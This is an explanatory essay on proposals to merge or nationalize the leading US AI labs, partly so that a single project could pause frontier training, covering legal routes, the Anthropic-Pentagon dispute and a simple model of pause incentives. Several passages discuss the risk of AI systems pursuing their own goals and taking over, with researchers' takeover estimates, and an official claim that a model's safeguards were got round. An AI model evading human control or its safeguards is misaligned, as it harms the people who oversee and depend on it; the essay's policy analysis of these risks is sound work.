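# Merging the leading US AI labs into a government project in order to slow AI down

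## What is being proposed, and who wants it?

A handful of American companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Since 2024, several writers and one congressional commission have urged the US government to draw that work into a national effort modelled on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Most of them want the United States to reach very powerful AI before China does. Others care more about how a government could use the time it gained. A single organisation might be able to pause when its newest system looks dangerous, which rival companies find very hard. Some on the American left now also call for seizing the companies outright, for different reasons.

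### Labs, compute and leads

The companies are known as frontier labs, a group that usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for researchers, customers and, above all, compute, meaning the specialised chips and chip time needed to train, test and run AI models. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model, so concerns about theft appear in nearly all the proposals.

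Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, already lags behind the work of making systems more capable. The gap may widen with automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that, according to insiders, the labs plan to scale up present methods until AI agents can do AI research, use those agents to build better agents, and repeat. The insiders had a much vaguer plan for controlling the later agents, which amounted to hoping that techniques untested on strong systems would work on them. If the loop runs as they expect, people might have months instead of years to notice a problem and fix it.

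A lab's lead over a rival is the time the rival would need to reach the lab's present level of capability, so a lab has a different lead over each rival. In a hypothetical case, lab A is two months ahead of lab B, also American, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. A's engineers see warning signs in their newest model and want six months to study it. If A stops alone, B overtakes it after two months, and for the other four the most capable model in the world belongs to a company that saw no reason to stop. A has lost customers and perhaps some of its best staff, and nobody is much safer. A can therefore use only two months of its nine-month lead over the Chinese lab. If A and B stopped together, they could take the full six months and A would still be three months ahead of the Chinese lab. Both might well prefer that to racing, but neither can be sure the other would keep to the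 agreement, and the promise gets harder to believe when more labs are close behind.

The example assumes a nine-month lead, which is generous. A rival who stole the model weights would close the gap at once, and Harris and Harris think American labs are so poorly guarded against Chinese spies that they have no real lead.

### What a merger would change

A merger would bring the frontier work and compute of the leading US labs under one organisation, by sale, agreement, order or law. That organisation would be under government control and would be the only one in the United States allowed to train frontier models. In the invented case, A and B would stop being rivals, so whoever ran the project could use the lead over China to slow down without worrying that B would overtake A.

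Ordinary regulation leaves the companies where they are. A regulator may demand safety tests, licences or reports, and may even block a release, but there are still five labs with five sets of investors, each guessing what the others will do next. (A rule that made all of them stop at once would get round this, so a merger isn't the only candidate.)

There are many options between leaving the labs fully private and nationalizing them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes a staged path. The government first monitors the labs through reporting and model evaluations, then attaches conditions to training runs and releases. After that it moves some of the work into classified settings and directs part of the labs' capacity. Formal seizure comes last, and probably only after a crisis. The earlier stages are called soft nationalization because state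 control grows while private owners keep the companies. An executive order of June 2026 falls near the start of this path. It created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to show the government their models before release, and it rejected licensing. The article concludes that soft nationalization has already begun and that formal nationalization is not close.

Nationalization and merger can each happen without the other. President Trump has shown interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs, and his administration has already taken one in the chipmaker Intel. But a government could own a tenth of every lab, or all of one, and the labs could still race each other. It could also let private firms combine without owning any of the merged company.

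### Winning a race

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. In June 2024 he published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*, about how soon very capable AI might arrive and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind. Fortune (2025) likens his hopes for it to George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the American diplomat's dispatch that alerted the US elite to the Soviet threat. The chapter on the state, *IV. The Project* in *Situational Awareness*, opens as a forecast. Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive": whether anyone likes it or not, the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across more or less all mental work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond them.)

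He expects Washington to respond late and suddenly, after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. His precedents are the atomic bomb and the Covid shutdown of March 2020, when the government went from official calm to trillions of dollars in emergency spending within a few weeks. Einstein's letter about the bomb reached Roosevelt in 1939, but Enrico Fermi, whose experiments would show that a chain reaction was possible, then had to wait months for a grant of $6,000. A US committee ignored a decisive British report for much of 1941, and the full-scale effort began only in December of that year. In both cases the government did eventually act, and his examples include no warnings that it never acted on.

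Aschenbrenner says the project could be a literal nationalization but need not be. He imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), in the same way that they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, because in the 1940s even the Vice President didn't know about the atomic bomb.

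He doesn't want startups to build superintelligence, partly because he thinks it will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon there is. He would rather have it under a system with elected governments, courts and an army with a habit of refusing illegal orders than in the hands of a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He also thinks no private company could stop a determined state from stealing it. Under his plan, Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would pool their resources with the Americans, as Britain did to build the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

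The remaining part is safety, where he comes closest to the people who want a slowdown. As in the invented case, he argues that competition could push every lab to race through the period in which AI automates its own improvement. In a sentence that others pick up, he writes that "we may want to 'spend some of our lead'" to gain time for solving safety problems, and that Western labs would have to coordinate to do it. He doesn't say how much of the lead he would spend. His one example is a decision on whether to delay the next training run by three months because the alignment measurements look ambiguous, while intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't resolve the dilemma. Later in the chapter, he writes that the first duty of whoever runs the project is to build AGI, and to build it fast.

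Aschenbrenner thinks a large lead would make a pause feasible, so getting the lead comes first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, he writes that every month of lead matters for safety too, because a tight race would force everyone to drop caution, and only a healthy lead leaves a margin of error. This view is coherent, but it requires the people who spent years building a lead to be willing to use it up, and the chapter gives little reason to expect that beyond the seriousness he hopes for in a government chain of command. He admits he is not confident that a government project would make such decisions competently, but he prefers it because the alternative looks to him like praying for the best.

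He also considers regulation, but sets it aside as too slow. He says it may suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but in the year he has in mind the situation would change every week, and he compares managing it to fighting a war. Someone who expects AI progress to stay gradual enough for tests and standards to keep up has much less reason to want a merger.

His forecast that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028 can't have failed yet. The labs are still separate, competing companies, but Washington has moved in his direction. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's refusal to allow certain military uses, and a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets that phrase as contingency planning.

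The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of the relationship with China, took up the Manhattan analogy five months after Aschenbrenner. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members voted for it. The report's definition of AGI is a little inconsistent. It starts with systems as good as people in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar.

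The recommendation comes with only two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the system the Pentagon uses to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The measures would pay several companies to go faster. Neither the recommendation nor the measures include a merger, a safety condition or a circumstance in which the programme should stop. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, and summarised the aim as being the first to achieve AGI.

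The recommendation drew criticism the day it appeared. The freelance journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter wrote that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The report's introduction does little to rebut this criticism. It mentions artificial intelligence once, last in a list of industries that Beijing subsidises, after chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. That is evidence of an industrial policy but not of a Chinese race to AGI, although an introduction may not give the whole case. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong flatly that China was racing towards AGI.

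The analogy with the Manhattan and Apollo projects is weakest on money. At its peak, each project cost about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* takes this comparison from Aschenbrenner and converts it into roughly $100 billion a year today. Private companies passed that figure some time ago. By the estimate that Harris and Harris use, the largest cloud companies were due to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it for AI. That is nearly a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. In 1942 only a government could or would pay for the bomb. The main thing a government could add to AI now is the authority to guard the work, give orders, and close competing projects.

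Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security. They spent twelve months interviewing more than a hundred people, from special forces operators to lab researchers, about how a national superintelligence project might work, and published the result in April 2025 with parts blacked out. They found that some of the demand for such a project came from inside the labs. During a visit for an earlier report, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research.

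The proposal leaves the project's legal form open but presents a public-private partnership as the expected one. It names the Department of Energy as the most likely supervisor because the department has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the officials and specialists consulted, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. The government would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control over the AI systems, and the chain of command. Private investors would keep paying for capabilities and earn a return from products that the project judged safe to sell. Public money would cover security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The merger appears in the footnotes. One says that the arrangement should concentrate investment in a single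 project, and the next suggests dividing revenue according to each company's market value at the time of "a potential merger between labs".

They want the United States first to delay China's progress, by methods they mostly redact, then to secure its own labs, and only then to push on towards a superintelligence it can control. They argue that nobody knows how hard control will be, so America can't count on getting enough time by running faster and must also hold China back. The proposal would therefore slow AI down, but chiefly in China. No national security professional they consulted took cooperation with China on this seriously, and they seem to share that view, though they are interested in future chips that could let each side verify what the other was doing.

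Harris and Harris still want ways to slow or stop the American project. Senior people from different parts of it would sign off on risky training runs, and an official for AI control would report directly to the leadership. They want the project to be able to halt if there are signs of a serious security breach, if the technical evidence suggests that control will be too difficult, or if oversight is about to fail. Until the control problem looks solvable, they would have the project prefer the narrowest tools that give the country an advantage. They also want to keep open the option of not building superintelligence at all. Their concern is that people could lose control of a superintelligence. Alignment researchers asked in private for the chance of this typically gave figures between 10 and 80 per cent. That range comes from conversations with twelve current or former lab researchers,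 so it is better evidence of the mood in the labs than of the actual probability.

### Buying time

For Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the purpose of such a project is to gain time for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans for different levels of political will to deal with the risk that AI systems turn out to have their own goals and take over, and says how much time each could provide. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and gives ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal of this kind from the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years, which the project uses for safety work. In Plan C only the leading company cares about the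 risk, so it uses its own lead of two to nine months and then hurriedly hands much of the work over to AI systems. In Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with a little compute. In Plan E almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements and can't be checked against past takeovers, but they suggest a useful pattern: more political will provides more time, which lowers the risk. Going by the ends of his two ranges, moving from Plan C to Plan B multiplies the available time by four to six, and only a government can make that move.

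Greenblatt defines Plan B by the length of the lead and who secures it. The definition doesn't include a merger, so anyone who cites it in support of a single project is adding a step. The government could lengthen the lead over China with tighter security and export controls, and leave the companies alone. But even if it stretched that lead from nine months to two years, lab A would still dare to use only two months of it, because lab B could catch up. For Plan B to produce safety work as well as a national advantage, something has to stop the American runners-up from using those two years to overtake the leader. A merger would do that, as would a binding order that all the labs slow down together, or an agreement among them that the government polices.

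Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of the AI companies matter most, rather than on Plan B. That makes sense if you doubt that the political will is coming. Aschenbrenner thinks government involvement is close to inevitable, while Greenblatt seems to expect less of it than he would like.

### Taking the labs from their owners

The newest of these calls comes from Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, who argued in a column for the news outlet Zeteo in the autumn of 2026 that the public should take over the AI companies. His argument does not rest on the race with China. After readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He contrasts this with France in the 1980s, where the state paid large sums for the firms it nationalized. He would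 use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct companies to put defence orders first.

The case begins with warnings from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He was responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had quit because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Ackerman notes that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that could cause extinction or hyping their product ahead of a stock-market listing. He doesn't think it matters much, because a few very rich men either hold a weapon of mass destruction or are defrauding the public and inflating a bubble that threatens the economy. They also intend to eliminate many white-collar jobs. Either way, he sees a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or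 the owners decide.

Some of this is polemic. Anthropic supports a draft bill that would have regulators block a model's release only if the expected harm exceeded fifty people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman says this means that, in Anthropic's opinion, a model should be permitted to kill or seriously injure up to fifty people, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't permit everything below it. His larger argument doesn't depend on this exaggeration, and it oddly overlaps with Aschenbrenner's. Both men think that the technology is a weapon and that private executives shouldn't command it. They disagree about the security state, which Aschenbrenner wants in charge and where Ackerman says this "deeply dangerous enterprise" is already embedding itself. The Defense Production Act is therefore an awkward tool for Ackerman, since its powers belong to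 the President and exist for national defence. It is also doubtful that the Act allows the government to take a company without paying, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

If the government seized the labs, it would still have to decide whether to train the next model and whether to merge the companies into one project or run them as five state-owned rivals.

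### One institution, opposite ends

Of these writers, only Aschenbrenner describes the labs merging as a central event. The Commission wants contracts, Harris and Harris want a supervised partnership that may lead to a merger, Greenblatt wants months and years of extra time, and Ackerman wants government ownership of the labs' property. A single project under state control could still serve nearly all of them, since each wants someone in government to be able to tell the labs what to do.

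If labs A and B merged and kept their nine-month lead over China, the project's director would decide how to use it. A director who takes the Commission's view would put all the chips into the next training run and try to extend the lead to twelve months. One who takes Greenblatt's view would stop and spend most of the nine months on alignment. One who takes Aschenbrenner's view would intend to spend some of them on alignment, but would check the intelligence reports on China every morning. All three would have the same organisation, staff and chips. Aschenbrenner wants the West to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation) so as to win, but concentrating the chips in one project would also make a halt effective, because hardly any frontier compute would be left outside it. *AI 2027* includes a similar idea in its more hopeful ending, where Washington pools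 the trailing labs' compute so that the leader can slow down.

People who want opposite things could therefore support the same bill, each expecting to control the outcome. Much would depend on the bill's wording. If Congress used the Commission's language, which makes racing the project's stated purpose, a director who halted training for six months would be going against the law that created the job. If the bill included the halting conditions that Harris and Harris propose, the director could cite the law to justify the halt.

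## How could Washington take over the labs, and what might break?

Before a director could halt anything, Washington would need some control over the labs. It could get that control in several ways, from a contract clause to buying whole companies, but only some of them would help with a pause. The invented case gives a rough test. Lab A wants six months to study its newest model, and lab B, two months behind, won't wait. A form of control helps if it lets someone in government stop both labs from training models as well as selling them.

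### The government as customer

The mildest way for the government to gain some control over the labs is as a customer. An agency can make its money conditional on safety tests or advance notice of large training runs, and a lab that dislikes the terms can turn the money down. The Pentagon could even pay one lab to wait, but another would carry on.

The one serious fight over such terms was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, threatened to use the Defense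 Production Act (DPA) to force Anthropic to change the terms, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former lab employee writing as jhallard. In March Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the government bar its contractors from using the company's products. Axios (2026) called this treatment typical for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite rulings. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation as invalid under the statute and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law in the California case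 required a bad motive on Anthropic's part, which neither court found, but the Washington majority read the other law as requiring none, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It was enough for the majority that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives would be lost if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malice.

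The second designation remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

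The ruling is awkward for anyone hoping for a slowdown. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) describes the test as whether a supplier's actions could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government thinks it needs. A lab that withdrew a model from military use because of warning signs would seem to meet that test, but one that only stopped training would not, so the ruling doesn't outlaw a pause. The ruling confirms the government's power to stop buying from a lab, and it is hard to see how the Pentagon could use that power to make an unwilling lab more careful. Losing the money alone wouldn't do it, because the whole $200 million contract came to less than half a per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was close to $47 billion by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

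### A share in the profits

On 28 September 2026, two TIME journalists asked President Trump whether he would nationalise the frontier labs, and he said no. When they asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the interview transcript, he also says that regulators can put companies out of business, and that America is winning by a lot and he wants to keep winning (TIME, 2026).

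Trump has Intel in mind as the model. The government acquired about a tenth of the company in 2025 in an investment of around $10 billion, and Reuters reported in May 2026 that the holding was worth more than $50 billion. Trump said then that he should have asked for more. The deal gave Washington no seat on Intel's board, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake in July 2026. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. The Miami Herald noted that nobody had explained how the government would acquire the shares or how many it might get.

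A government stake in the labs like the one in Intel would not help with a pause, because owning 5 per cent of a lab wouldn't give the government the power to stop it. The stake might also do harm. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, and that the government would then have a financial reason to help the company grow. If two labs halted training for six months and their valuations fell, the Treasury would share the loss. On the other hand, a government that held shares in both labs would have no particular reason to care which of them won.

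Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-off tax, paid in shares, that would give the public 50 per cent of the big AI companies. If those shares carried votes, the government might be able to tell two rival labs to stop on the same day, even if they remained separate companies. Sanders presents the plan as a way of sharing wealth, but it would go further towards a single project than anything Trump has floated. It would also cost the Treasury nothing up front. Fortune objects that taking a stake in companies that burn through tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout, but credits Sanders with at least collecting the equity before more of the cash is spent.

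The government can influence a company without owning shares in it. In November 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs depend on, reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint reports that the board allegedly changed its mind under intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time, though Trump has since said it is probably not too late to buy in.

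### A veto

The government could gain a veto over the labs' decisions, such as starting a training run or releasing a model. Congress could create the veto by requiring licences, or the government could get it through board seats or a special class of share. Washington went further in 2008, when it took charge of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies that it considered too important to let collapse.

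A veto over training runs is the smallest form of control that would solve A's problem, provided it covers every lab. An official would refuse B's next run while A studied its own model. But the official couldn't make either lab spend the idle time on safety, and a lab might keep improving its systems with runs just below the size that triggers a review. A veto over releases would do much less, because B could keep training a stronger model and using it internally, which is where automated AI research would happen.

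Washington has no formal veto over model releases, and the June 2026 executive order on pre-release access is voluntary. But that same month the government held up a model that its developer considered ready. The Cairo Review describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a way round its safeguards, though they gave no evidence, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. Nobody seems to have had clear authority to decide, and the Cairo Review thinks that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the process. The episode suggests that the US government can delay a release when it is worried enough. But the model already existed, so the restriction is little evidence of whether officials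 would interrupt a training run.

### Orders under a law made for steel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, with steel and shipbuilding in mind. The President can use it to put defence orders first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government can also use it to collect information about an industry, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters.

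The President could plausibly use the Act to claim priority on chip time or to allocate it. The legal basis for ordering a new product is weaker. jhallard points out that it is unclear whether the law can compel a company to make something new even when the product is a ventilator, which engineers can at least specify. Nobody can write a precise specification for "Claude with the same abilities and no refusals". An order to stop training fits the Act worst, since the Act exists to get things made. A lawyer might present a pause as an allocation that reserves most of A's and B's chips for defence-related safety testing for six months, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that. The President in *AI 2027* uses the Act more boldly, to move the trailing companies' compute to the leader.

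In 1952 the Supreme Court limited the president's power to seize private companies. President Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike during the Korean War, had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The DPA did contain a procedure for condemning property, but Truman's lawyers considered it too slow for the emergency, and Congress let that part of the Act lapse the following year. A president who wanted to seize a lab today would therefore need to find another statute or get Congress to pass a new one.

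Passing a new law has become harder for Trump. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in November 2026, according to his interview in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), so from January he would need Democratic votes. Some Democrats may like Sanders's idea of public ownership, but fewer will want to hand the companies to Trump.

### Buying the chips, or the companies

If the government forced B to sell its compute to A, B could no longer overtake A, and A could wait its six months. jhallard thinks a lab could start using another lab's existing data centres within weeks if it knew how to run them, whereas redirecting new chip orders would take months or years. But labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so the government would often have to direct the order at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose other customers also depend on those machines. The labs have also signed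 purchase commitments worth tens of billions of dollars, which somebody would have to honour. A forced sale also wouldn't reduce the total amount of compute, so if A changed its mind about waiting, it could train its next model with twice the chips.

Buying the labs outright would give the government every power over them at once, but it would be very expensive. CoinGape reports that OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. jhallard put the labs' market value at about 25 times their revenue in early 2026. At that multiple, Anthropic's $47 billion in revenue would make it worth about $1.2 trillion, though this is only a rough guess. Together the two would cost around $2.6 trillion, more than a year of federal discretionary spending, and the other labs would add to that. The price would also move as soon as the government showed interest, because talk of seizure would frighten investors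 and push it down. The owners would then sue for the value their shares had before the talk began.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division pose a different problem, because each belongs to a company worth more than $1 trillion with many other businesses. Nobody seriously proposes nationalizing Google's search engine, but buying only the lab would be difficult too. DeepMind's models run inside Google's products, on its chips and in its data centres, and Google's long-term plans assume that it will have the next model as well. A government might decide that this was too much trouble and merge only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google would then be in the position of lab B, and the new project would have the same reason not to stop that lab A had before.

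DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Congress can bind its American parent but can't order British researchers to work on an American defence project, and the British government would want a say. Many researchers in the American offices are foreign citizens, and US security clearances normally require citizenship. Aschenbrenner's plan to bring Britain and other allies into the project would ease these problems, but more governments would have to agree before anyone could start or stop work.

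A cheaper way to merge the companies would be for owners to exchange their shares for shares in a joint venture, in proportion to each company's market value, much as Harris and Harris suggest for dividing revenue. The Treasury would not have to buy anything. Owners would have to agree, and the government would have to waive its usual objection to competitors combining, but both seem more plausible than the government paying $2.6 trillion. Owners would be most likely to agree if they were short of money or feared a worse outcome.

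### What walks out of the door

Even if the government solved the legal and funding problems, it would own buildings, chips, code and model weights, which jhallard argues is much less than a frontier lab. Nobody has a reliable recipe for the best models. Engineers can't always explain why a training run succeeds or disappoints, and a few specialists hold much of the useful knowledge. Those specialists could leave, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Higher pay might not keep them, because many of the most important researchers are already rich and many chose their employer for its mission. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals on enormous pay packages, but by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up.

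jhallard then imagines how coercion would go, using the Anthropic dispute as a starting point. The government first compels access to an existing model, which falls behind the competition within about three months. It demands the newest model and finds that the refusals it dislikes are part of the model's training. After a legal battle, it forces the company to produce a version without them. Staff do as they are told but stop working late, and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave over the course of a month, probably beginning with alignment researchers. Investors take fright, the company can't meet its bills for compute, and the government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work. By the end the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

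This story is invented, as its author says, and each step makes the next a little worse, with no chance of recovery. It also concerns a single lab under pressure while its rivals stay free, so customers and staff can leave for somewhere better, and the captured model becomes outdated as other labs improve theirs. If all the American labs were merged, customers and staff would have no domestic alternatives, and if the project paused, its model would become outdated only as fast as foreign labs caught up. Someone who wants a slowdown might even welcome some of the sluggishness, but should worry about who leaves first. A project that lost its alignment researchers in the first month would be slow, but it would have fewer people who knew how to use the extra time.

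Some staff might stay. The researcher who privately asked Jeremie Harris to recommend nationalization presumably would have. Much would depend on the project's purpose. People who would resign rather than remove a model's restrictions on surveillance might stay for a well-funded attempt to make AI safe, while others might accept the surveillance work and leave a safety project. Losing staff could also matter less if AI systems come to do most of the research, because more of the know-how would then be in weights and code, which a government can seize.

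### Control by degrees

These difficulties are the main reason to expect soft nationalization instead of a merger. Washington mainly wants to keep its military and technological advantage, and officials tend to believe that competition between private companies created that advantage and that a merger would damage it. Frontier AI also already involves over a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of people, far more than nuclear physics did when the government took it over. Cheaper tools can meet most of the same needs. The government could post permanent inspectors inside the labs, as it does at nuclear power stations, require approval for large training runs, or put its own people on the boards. If it can get what it wants from some mixture of these, it has little reason to buy the companies.

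Events since 2024 fit the forecast well. Washington has used Anthropic's contract to put pressure on the company, delayed a release and talked about shares, and no lab has lost its owners. But the forecast is also hard to get wrong, because soft nationalization covers almost anything a government might do to an AI company, including things it does to banks and airlines. The firmer part of the forecast is that there will be no merger without a shock. The Cairo Review lists events that could supply the shock: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. A merger might begin with a pause if a dangerous model prompted it, but almost certainly not if a Chinese breakthrough did.

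The same argument implies that the US government won't slow frontier development without an agreement that includes China. If so, Washington may well acquire a veto over training runs but not want to use it. Not merging the labs might then matter less than supporters of a merger think, because the obstacle would be the government's aims. But a future government with different aims would already have inspectors and approval rules in place, and could stop A and B by sending them a letter.

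### Thierer's objection

Adam Thierer rejects both sudden and gradual nationalization in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft". He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralised experiment. In his view, competition shows which ideas work because many firms try things and many of them fail. Under state ownership, officials would instead decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows that this harms innovation and free speech.

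This seems largely right as an objection to equity stakes. A government that owns part of OpenAI and also decides which models are safe to release has a conflict of interest, and its decisions would be suspect even when they were sound. The argument about innovation is much weaker against a merger meant to slow AI down, because slower progress at the frontier is the merger's purpose. The frontier is also a poor example of the market Thierer describes. jhallard counts three or four companies that can produce a leading model, and newcomers would need billions of dollars to join them. Thierer could reply that safety research needs competition too. Several labs trying different alignment methods may find one that works sooner than a merged project committed to its director's favourite.

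Thierer would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Taxes would spread the wealth without giving the government shares in the labs, which answers Sanders fairly well. But they wouldn't help lab A, which would still have lab B two months behind it. A general rule could help A if it required every lab to stop at the same point, but he would probably see a six-month halt to training as one more plan imposed from the top.

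## Would one project find it easier to pause than several?

People who want a slowdown expect that if Washington got past the legal problems and put the labs under one director, that director would pause more readily than five rival chief executives.

A lab that pauses loses customers, staff and its place at the front straight away. Pausing lowers the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system, but everyone shares that benefit, including the rivals who kept training. So, like lab A in the invented case, a lab has a strong reason to stop only if it expects the others to stop too. The labs can't see each other's training runs, so each has to guess whether the others will stop. The director of a single project would have to guess only about the foreign labs, which are further behind.

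Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few" means three, a lab that paused for six weeks would lose nearly half its lead over the next American lab. A merged project that paused for as long would lose between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China.

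The argument doesn't establish what the labs want. Each might gladly stop once it knew that the others had, which game theorists call an assurance game. In that case the labs lack only trust, which inspectors with access to every lab might supply. But each lab might instead prefer to carry on while the others stopped, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Better information wouldn't help then, because a lab that knew its rivals had stopped would also know that it could win, so somebody would need the power to make it stop. Labs probably differ on this, and the same lab could change its mind as the prize gets bigger.

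### Five labs, one director

Suppose there are five labs, and each would respond to an alarming discovery by halting for six months with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. Both numbers are made up, and the 0.8 is meant to make the labs look fairly responsible. The chance that all five halt is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so a merger makes a full pause more likely only if the government would pause with a probability above 0.33. A government with a 0.4 chance of pausing would meet that condition, despite being half as likely to pause as any one lab. A government that merged the labs to win a race might well have only a 0.2 chance, which would make a full pause less likely than with separate labs.

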